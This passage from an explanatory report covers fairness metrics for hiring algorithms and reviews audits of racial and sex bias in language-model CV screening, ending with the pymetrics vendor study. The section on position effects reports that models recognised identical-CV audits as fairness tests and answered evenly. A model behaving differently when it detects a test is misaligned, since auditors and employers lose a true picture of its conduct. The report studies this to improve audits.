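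Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, that means

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2.

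The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which describes a tool that never makes a mistake. So an imperfect tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal. Nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of recruiters would have the same problem as the software.

This work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that equally reliable ratings would produce unequal error rates, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

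The conflict may be easier to tolerate in hiring. Qualified people whom the tool rejects have the strongest complaint, and the tool in the example rejects the same share of them in both groups. Its recommendations are also equally reliable for both groups. Unqualified applicants' chances of being recommended differ between the groups, but an employer could reasonably accept that. Not every tool can achieve this combination. The employer would still need to explain the impact ratio of 0.4, and could justify it by saying that fewer applicants in one group are qualified only if that is true.

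### When the base rates come from biased labels

An employer does not observe who is qualified, so it calculates the base rates from a training label, such as a manager's rating. Suppose that 50 people in group B are qualified, just as in group A, but managers rate only 20 of them as qualified. The tool passes 20 people from group B, so it passes at most 40% of the 50 who are qualified, compared with 80% in group A. An audit based on the ratings would still show 80% for both groups, and the tool would appear to offer equal opportunity.

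In that case the true base rates are equal, so the employer cannot use the theorem to excuse a conflict between the fairness measures. The theorem proves that fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ, but showing that base rates differ at a particular firm requires separate evidence. Chouldechova raises the same concern about her own data, which record only the reoffending that was detected. In the national figures she cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, the fairness measures for both groups could be misleading.

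Even with accurate labels, a firm usually cannot measure equal opportunity. It can see how the people it hired performed, so it can check whether its recommendations were equally reliable. But to calculate the share of qualified applicants it selected, it would also need outcomes for the people it rejected, which it usually lacks because of selective labels.

### Changing only the name

A correspondence audit doesn't need labels showing which applicants are qualified. If two applications differ only in the name, they should get the same result whether or not the applicant is qualified. An auditor testing software can submit the same CV twice, changing only the name. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so Kline and colleagues randomised the other details.

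The audit is also more sensitive than the four-fifths rule. Kline and colleagues found contact rates for Black and white names that give an impact ratio of 0.92. An enforcement agency using the rule would not have flagged that gap, even though the names caused it.

A name-swap test can only find bias that works through the name. A model that isn't given names but marks down graduates of women's colleges would have a name-swap gap of zero, however few women it selected. Conversely, a tool may take points off for women's names and still pass men and women at the same rate because the women who applied were stronger candidates.

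### Ranked lists

Recruiters who search a database see a ranking, and they look mostly at the top. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the measures that LinkedIn adopted for this situation. *Skew* compares a group's share of the top *k* places with the share it ought to have:

Skew(A, *k*) = ln(share of A in the top *k* / desired share of A)

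A skew of zero means the group has exactly its desired share. Half the desired share gives −0.69, and double gives +0.69. The paper's example gives −0.3 for half the desired share, which is the base-10 logarithm of one half. The desired share is a policy choice and could be the group's share of qualified candidates, as in that example, or a legal or voluntary target.

Suppose the desired shares are 60% men and 40% women, and two tools each recommend three men and two women. The first ranks them man, man, man, woman, woman, and the second alternates, starting with a man. Over all five places, both lists have a skew of zero. Over the top four, the women's skew is −0.47 in the first list and +0.22 in the second. Over the top three, the first list has no women, so the women's skew is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

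Because skew depends so much on *k*, Geyik and colleagues also use normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), which covers the whole list. For each position *i*, it measures how far the mix of people in the top *i* places is from the desired mix:

KL(*i*) = sum over groups of [share in the top *i* × ln(share in the top *i* / desired share)]

NDKL is the weighted average of these values, with a weight of 1/log₂(*i* + 1) that makes early positions count for more.

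| Position | Weight | KL, men first | KL, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| **NDKL** | | **0.38** | **0.18** |

A perfect score is zero, but no list of five can reach it with these targets, since the person in first place cannot be 60% male. The alternating list's 0.18 is the lowest possible value. An NDKL from a short list therefore means little unless it is compared with the lowest value any ordering could achieve. NDKL also doesn't show which group the bias favors. When the desired shares are equal, a list that puts men first has the same NDKL as one that puts women first to the same extent, so an auditor needs skew to find out which group is disadvantaged.

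### Adding up different jobs

Vendors often report a single impact ratio for all their clients combined, which can completely hide bias. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Passed from A | Passed from B | Lower impact ratio | Size of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
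| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |

Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Bommasani and colleagues, who found that this had happened at pymetrics, compare it to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Each job has a significant disparity, but the pooled figures show none. They argue that auditors should test each position separately, as US guidelines do, whereas New York City's audit rules appear to let vendors combine results from all positions.

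Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a tool passes 60% of applicants for job 1 and 20% for job 2, with the same rates for both groups. If 150 people from A and 50 from B apply for job 1, and 50 from A and 150 from B apply for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. The impact ratio is 0.6 only because more people from B applied for the job that was harder to get. The screening tool did not cause that difference, but it may be worth investigating, perhaps by looking at who saw the advertisements.

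When each job is tested separately, even a tool with no bias would produce about 50 significant results in 1,000 jobs by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged jobs are false alarms. The correction removed 54 of the 136 positions they had initially flagged for Black applicants. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

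### Small groups and missing data

Disparities can also cancel out within a single job. If a tool passes 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size, then men and women both pass at a rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. The disparity is visible only when race and gender are examined together.

In these intersectional comparisons, a group's impact ratio can fall even if its selection rate doesn't, because the benchmark is the most selected group, and the top rate tends to be higher when there are more groups. In the pymetrics data, white applicants had an impact ratio of 0.96 when Bommasani and colleagues compared races. When they split each race by sex, the ratio was 0.92 for white men and 0.91 for white women, although the selection rate for both was still about 58%. So a lower ratio after a split is not enough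 to show that women of a given race fare worse than men of that race. Splitting also makes each group smaller. Dividing 100 applicants by two sexes and four races leaves an average of 12 or 13 people per group, too few for the significance test to detect anything but a very large gap.

Employers often do not know which group each applicant belongs to. About 60% of the race data for pymetrics applicants were missing, partly because each client decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect this made them undercount adverse impact, because it excluded many smaller positions. Missing answers could also make the ratios too high or too low if people who decline to state their race differ from those who state it.

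The alternative is to infer a person's group, for example from a first name. Wrong guesses tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. If the true selection rates of two equally large groups are 60% and 40%, and the auditor misclassifies a quarter of each group, the measured rates are 55% and 45%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The US may lose one source of comparison data. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a tool's selection rates from them. But without them the public would have less information about demographic trends, such as how many women hold top positions at US companies.

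### A fair tool can be useless

None of the parity measures can show that a tool is good at choosing staff, because random selection can satisfy them. A lottery that passes one applicant in five has equal selection rates, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a name-swap gap of zero, apart from chance differences. If the base rates are equal, it can also be calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a tool that, in this case, assigns everyone the same score, the average chance of being qualified. It meets all three of their conditions without distinguishing between any two people.

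An employer needs evidence of *validity*, meaning that the scores predict job performance. A common measure is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction. The performance measure must itself be unbiased. Only people who were hired have performance data, so the correlation among them may differ from the correlation among all applicants.

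A test's validity also affects how to judge a disparity. If the test predicts performance well, an employer has some defence for an impact ratio of 0.7, though a weaker one if another test would predict as well with a smaller gap. If it predicts nothing, the employer is rejecting a larger share of one group for no benefit. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which was true of pymetrics, because they had no independent data on applicants' ability or the models' accuracy. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the clients equally well.

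### Diversity within a team and access to teams

Hiring measures compare groups of applicants. Team-selection measures look at either how mixed each team is or whether people from every group get onto teams. A standard measure of the mix is the Blau index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the team. It is the probability that two members drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different groups. A team of one woman and four men has an index of 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32, and an all-male team has an index of 0. The measure of access to teams is a selection rate, the share of a group's members who have a place on at least one team.

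Consider a company with 32 men and 8 women that needs eight teams of five. People may serve on more than one team.

| Arrangement | Women on each team | Average Blau index | Women with a place | Men with a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women spread out | 1 on every team | 0.32 | 100% | 100% |
| Women clustered | 5 on one team, 3 on another, 0 on the other six | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Same two women on four teams each | 1 on every team | 0.32 | 25% | 100% |

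Clustering the women gives everyone access but leaves six teams without a woman. Using the same two women repeatedly makes every team as diverse as spreading all eight out would, but six women get no place and the other two do four times the work. If a vendor reported only the average diversity of its recommended teams, this arrangement would look the same as spreading all eight out. The two goals can also conflict. To put two women on every team, the company would have to fill 16 places with 8 women, so the women would serve on twice as many teams on average and men would lose eight places.

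Demographic parity is awkward to apply to a single team. Loghmani and Fani (2023), in *Bootless Application of Greedy Re-ranking Algorithms in Fair Neural Team Formation*, studied a model that recommends film casts and crews. They compared popular people, who had worked on many films, with people who had worked on few. Under their definition of parity, if 10% of the workforce is popular, then 10% of each team should be. For a team of five that is half a person, so the target makes sense only as an average over many teams.

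Loghmani and Fani measured fairness with NDKL. Random selection scored 0.007, which is close to perfect, while their trained models scored 0.23 and 0.28. But NDKL depends on the order in which a model ranks people, and the members of a finished team have no rank. The man-first list of three men and two women has an NDKL of 0.38 and the alternating list has an NDKL of 0.18, but both would produce teams with the same mix.

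## Do today's language models treat equally qualified candidates differently?

Many do, though usually not by much. Most models released since 2024 slightly favour women and Black candidates, whereas human employers have tended to favour white ones. Some of the newest models show almost no difference in the simplest tests, but those tests leave out much of what a real recruiter would tell the model. Adding those details has made apparently neutral models favour Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

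### Ways to ask a model about a CV

An employer can ask a language model to score a CV out of 100, to say yes or no to an interview, or to pick the best of several CVs. Another method, retrieval, takes less computation. The model turns each CV and the job description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and the software shortlists the CVs whose embeddings are most similar to the job description's. A name in the CV's text can change its embedding.

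*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six of these formats on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing known qualifications. Scores out of 100 generally reflected the changes better than yes-or-no answers did. When a software engineer's CV lost three required qualifications, one model, MiniMax-M3, cut its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the engineer every time. Similarly, a yes-or-no audit can miss a bias if the model approves almost everyone, because a lower score for one group rarely changes an answer.

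### The reversal

The largest comparison of models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), copies the audit that Kline and colleagues ran on human employers. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that differences within a pair would come from the name.

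Only the pairs with two different answers affect the result. If the model approves only the white candidate in *b* pairs and only the Black candidate in *c* pairs, out of *N* pairs in all, then

gap in percentage points = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *N* was 24,024, so white names had an advantage of 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. The table shows which group each model favoured and by how many points, or "none" if the gap was not statistically significant.

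| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | None | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | Black, 0.37 | None |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | None | Women, 0.68 |
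| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | Black, 0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None | None |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

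(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 a year too early.)

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later rounds of training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The evidence for overcorrection is stronger than that for the return to neutrality, which comes only from OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The evidence for the old bias also comes from a single model, so the audit cannot show that models from 2023 generally favoured white men.

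Most of these gaps are too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap in favor of women. The model approved about 25% of candidates overall, so the gap implies approval rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

Names can affect individual results even when the average gap is zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. This is fair to the groups on average but arbitrary for individuals. Roy and colleagues similarly found that Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference overall, but for one version of an IT worker's CV, GPT-oss-120b scored "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, so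 some may be noise.

### The same model with the opposite bias

Release dates cannot explain all the disagreement between audits, because two audits of GPT-3.5 reached opposite conclusions about sex. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned work histories, skills and names at random rather than matching candidates in pairs, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher out of 100, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

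Such small differences in average scores can still affect who gets through. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of 0.3 points could mean that 6 in every 100 CVs dropped by five points. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with similar white men, Black women's chances of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 percentage points higher, and Black men's 1.4 percentage points lower.

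Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The two teams' results may differ because they used different versions of the model, but the test format is also a plausible cause. In the yes-or-no audit, the model approved 91% of candidates, so names affected the outcome only for those it was close to rejecting. The 80-point cut-off affects candidates much nearer the top.

The researchers who scored the 361,000 CVs later extended the experiment to four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), they report that all five models scored women higher than men and most scored Black men below white men. Gao and colleagues report racial gaps only for men and women combined, so an advantage for Black women could mask a penalty for Black men.

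Whether a model favours men or women can also depend on which decision the auditor asks for, so an audit of hiring alone can miss bias in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models 120 real CVs under different names or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be recommended for hiring than men with identical CVs, and they usually got higher ratings for their qualifications. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men, though across all industries the gap was under 3 cents.

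### What a realistic prompt brings out

Most of these audits give the model little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether that matters. They added names and pronouns that signalled race and sex to real CVs of IT workers, then asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the average racial gap was no more than about 2 points for any model.

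They then added the company's name, the location of the job and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's description, all seven models favoured Black candidates, by an average of 2 to 12 points. The models generally favoured women too, but by less. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir had similar effects. The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

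None of the four instructions worked reliably. The table shows by how many points each model favoured Black candidates when the prompt included Meta's description.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Strong warning against favouring or penalising any group | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
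| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement of fairness principles | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

With the legal reminder, GPT-4o showed its smallest gap and Claude its largest. An employer could not have predicted this without testing its own model and prompt. The published results include no run without an instruction, so they show that bias persisted despite the instructions, but not whether the instructions reduced it. Gerszberg and colleagues, who did include such a baseline, found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire anyone.

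Karvonen and Marks also had models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. In the Meta setting, this cut the average racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. When they added an instruction that only the top 10% of candidates should pass, the gap rose to between 5 and 8 points. They conclude that bias depends on unpredictable interactions within the prompt, but approval rates may explain part of the pattern. Mistral approved about 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% with Meta's description, and the models that gave reasons became more selective again under the 10% rule. A model that rejects more people makes more close decisions, in which a candidate's name can change the outcome. Selectivity cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of candidates in the simple setting with a racial gap of only about 1 point.

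A recruiter who read the reasoning would not have noticed the bias. The researchers found no mention of race or sex in it, including for 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from the military would transfer to the private sector, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

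Removing names from the CVs did not solve the problem either. The researchers instead signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, for Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. The four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) favoured the historically Black colleges' alumni, by an average of 7.6 points in the worst case.

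### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving an activation along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. The edit for race has four steps, which the researchers carried out at every layer:

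1. Run the model on prompts that differ in the person's race, and average the activations separately for Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *m*.
4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation *v* to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

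Suppose the average activation along the race direction is 4 for white people and 2 for Black people. The edit sets every activation to 3 along that direction, whatever the name on the CV, and leaves the other directions unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

They found the directions using a separate set of artificial scenarios, but the edit also reduced the average gaps on the real CVs to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It even reduced the bias from college names, although the artificial scenarios did not use colleges as a signal. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

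The edit did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and that of the worst-affected model, Gemma-3 12B, by 3.7. The edit also changed how strict some models were, a side effect that gets less attention in the paper. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B's approval rate rose from 54% to 67%. That is higher than the 59% it had approved before the edit among Black candidates, whom it favoured, so it became more lenient towards everyone, and an employer would have to reset the pass mark.

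The method also requires access to the model's activations. An employer can edit a model it runs itself, but it would need the developer to make the change to models such as GPT-4o or Claude.

### The wording of the advertisement

The way an employer describes a job can also unintentionally change a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Each candidate's profile explicitly stated their sex or race.

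Women scored 6.72 on average for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for jobs advertised with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores changed less, from 6.85 to 7.11. Women scored only 0.13 points below men for the "competitive" jobs and 0.42 points above them for the "collaborative" ones, although the paper describes this pattern as a penalty for women.

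For race, the researchers wrote one version of each advertisement that welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds and another that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way of excluding people.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

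The "cultural fit" wording lowered Black candidates' scores the most, by 2.2 points, but white candidates still had the lowest average. In these models, this wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given candidates who weren't white. The models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in commercial models.

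### Position, and tests that models recognise

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that some recent models are close to neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro), Moonshot (Kimi K3) and Alibaba (Qwen3.5) on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, and fixed their main test before collecting data. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other names, or between men and women, showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher, and the gap in shortlisting was about 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

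The order of the candidates had at least as much effect as their names. The candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four. Roy and colleagues found a much larger effect that favoured the candidate listed second. All four of their models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that compares candidates side by side should therefore repeat each comparison in a different order. In an audit that always listed the white candidate first, an effect of position would look like an effect of race.

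Vohra and Ravikiran also found that a familiar kind of audit may not measure anything. When they showed the models one CV under four names of different races, the models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked, described the request as a fairness test. But the models also ranked CVs equally every time when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal rankings of identical CVs are therefore weak evidence that race would not affect a model's rankings when the candidates differ. So Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing CVs of different quality and balancing the names across them. With extra data, this test ruled out a racial penalty in hiring as large as one an earlier study had reported for charity applications.

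However, both this audit and the audit of 14 models used minimal prompts, without a page about company culture. They therefore do not show that newer models would pass the test that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 failed.

### What a name signals

A name can signal class, age or foreignness as well as race, and some names are more common than others. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) showed how much these differences can matter. They added names to more than 500 real CVs and used three embedding models to match them to job descriptions in nine occupations. In each test, they checked whether Black or white names were significantly more common among the 10% of CVs that matched best.

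White names did better in 85.1% of the tests, though this figure doesn't measure how much better. Black men's names never did better than white men's. But to reflect the US population, the researchers had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The 85.1% figure may therefore partly reflect a preference for common names. The original names may still be more realistic, because white applicants do tend to have more common names.

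The way a prompt signals race can change the size and even the direction of the measured bias, as Tonneau and colleagues found in an experiment with 14.8 million prompts, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Some models also score candidates differently when a CV includes any name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, a difference that comparing only the named CVs would miss.

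### Are these models still in use?

The best evidence on models an employer might use now comes from that audit, which tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and others, and from Roy and colleagues' tests of recent open-weight models. The evidence that Black men do worse comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and Google and Anthropic have since retired two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gerszberg and colleagues published in 2026, but their work builds on a 2024 thesis and includes models as old as LLaMA 2.

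Anyone who has downloaded an old model can keep running it, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has the largest racial gap in the audit of 14 models. These audits also test models on their own, but an employer usually buys a product whose vendor has chosen the model and written the prompt. Both the model and the prompt affect the result, so the employer needs to test the product as its recruiters use it, and again whenever the vendor changes either one.

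### A correction or a new unfairness?

Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as unfair because it means the screener does not treat applicants equally. If a model rejects a white man's CV but would have accepted it under a Black woman's name, he can make the same complaint as the Black applicants whom human employers ignored. Under US law, that complaint is disparate treatment whichever group benefits.

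Other researchers reject identical treatment as the ideal. Wilson and Caliskan cite the view that fair AI hiring must account for imbalances of power in society. On that view, a one-point advantage in screening is minor compared with the disadvantages Black applicants face elsewhere, including from human recruiters. Another argument concerns accuracy and follows the same logic as bias reversal. If past employers held Black workers to a higher standard, identical CVs would understate a Black applicant's ability. A correspondence audit cannot test this because its fictitious candidates never do the job. An employer who acted on this argument would still be judging individuals by their race.

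Even people who favour correcting for past discrimination have reasons to object to this correction. No employer chose it, and it does not reliably reach the people it would be meant to help. The models that gave Black women higher scores often gave Black men lower ones, and models that favoured women in hiring often suggested lower pay for them. Its size also varies arbitrarily. Mistral's preference for Black candidates ranged from 4 to 15 points depending on which instruction against bias the prompt contained. An employer that wants to offset past discrimination would do better to set an explicit goal, which it can defend, measure and drop when no longer needed.

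## What happens when many employers use the same screening vendor?

If a vendor's model misjudges an applicant, every company that uses it may reject that person, whereas a recruiter's mistake affects only one job. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hiring has moved in that direction. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue, according to a report that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

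Outsiders can seldom study the effects, because an employer sees only its own applicants and vendors rarely share their data. But pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests, gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The contract let pymetrics remove confidential company information from the paper but not veto its findings. Each applicant had a single ID across all employers, so the researchers could follow the same person across companies.

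### How pymetrics tried to prevent bias

pymetrics did not ignore the risk of bias. "We proactively debias each of our algorithms", pymetrics (2023) wrote in a white paper. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how this worked:

1. pymetrics trains a model on how at least 50 of the client's employees play the games, using 64 measurements per player.
2. pymetrics runs the model on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and sex. It contains equal shares of each group that US regulators track.
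3. A data scientist searches for the set of measurements that predicts best with the least disparity. If any group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, pymetrics does not release the model.
4. After release, pymetrics repeats the check on real applicants, and says it replaces any model that fails.

Some clients preferred three or five grades to a simple yes or no at the 0.5 cut-off.

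Wilson and colleagues audited this process in summer 2020. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to their university, which it paid before it saw the results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but the auditors kept the final say over its content. The auditors read the code behind seven models that pymetrics had built for clients. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, but failed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

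The audit tested only whether, before a model's release, the software did what pymetrics said it did. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or whether pymetrics carried out the later checks on applicants. They also could not establish whether the test group resembled the people who apply for a particular job.

### Disparities in individual jobs

Researchers at pymetrics had also published pooled results for its applicants, which met the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled their data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The paper's overall impact ratios are 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.87 for Asian applicants, both above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

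The results differed when they tested each position separately. This table counts only positions that still showed adverse impact after correction for the number of tests.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 5,232 (0.82%) |
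| Missing recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

News coverage tended to lead with the figure of one in four Black applications. That figure is much higher than the share of positions affected, 10.62%, because those positions attracted many applicants. The 10.62% is based on only the 772 of the 1,746 positions that had enough data on race.

"Missing recommendations" are the extra ones a group would have received if the model had passed its members at the same rate as the group with the highest pass rate. They amount to 29 for every 100 Black applications to the affected positions, and 25 for every 100 Asian applications. Most people who pass a screen don't get hired, and the researchers didn't know whom the employers chose, so these figures don't measure lost jobs. The calculation also assumes that every group's pass rate rises to the highest group's. To equalise the rates without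 recommending more people overall, a vendor would have to lower the highest group's rate, and fewer additional Black and Asian applicants would be recommended.

About 17% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men.

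Most applicants have no race on record, which makes these figures less certain. It is also unclear how many of the positions fall under US law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London.

### How a model can pass the test and fail in use

The audit and the new study are consistent with each other. The auditors checked whether models were fair to pymetrics's test group, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants, who may differ from that group. Suppose a model favours cautious players, and half of the Black and half of the white players in the test group are cautious. The model passes with an impact ratio of 1. A bank then uses it for a job where 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants are cautious. The impact ratio for that job is 0.75.

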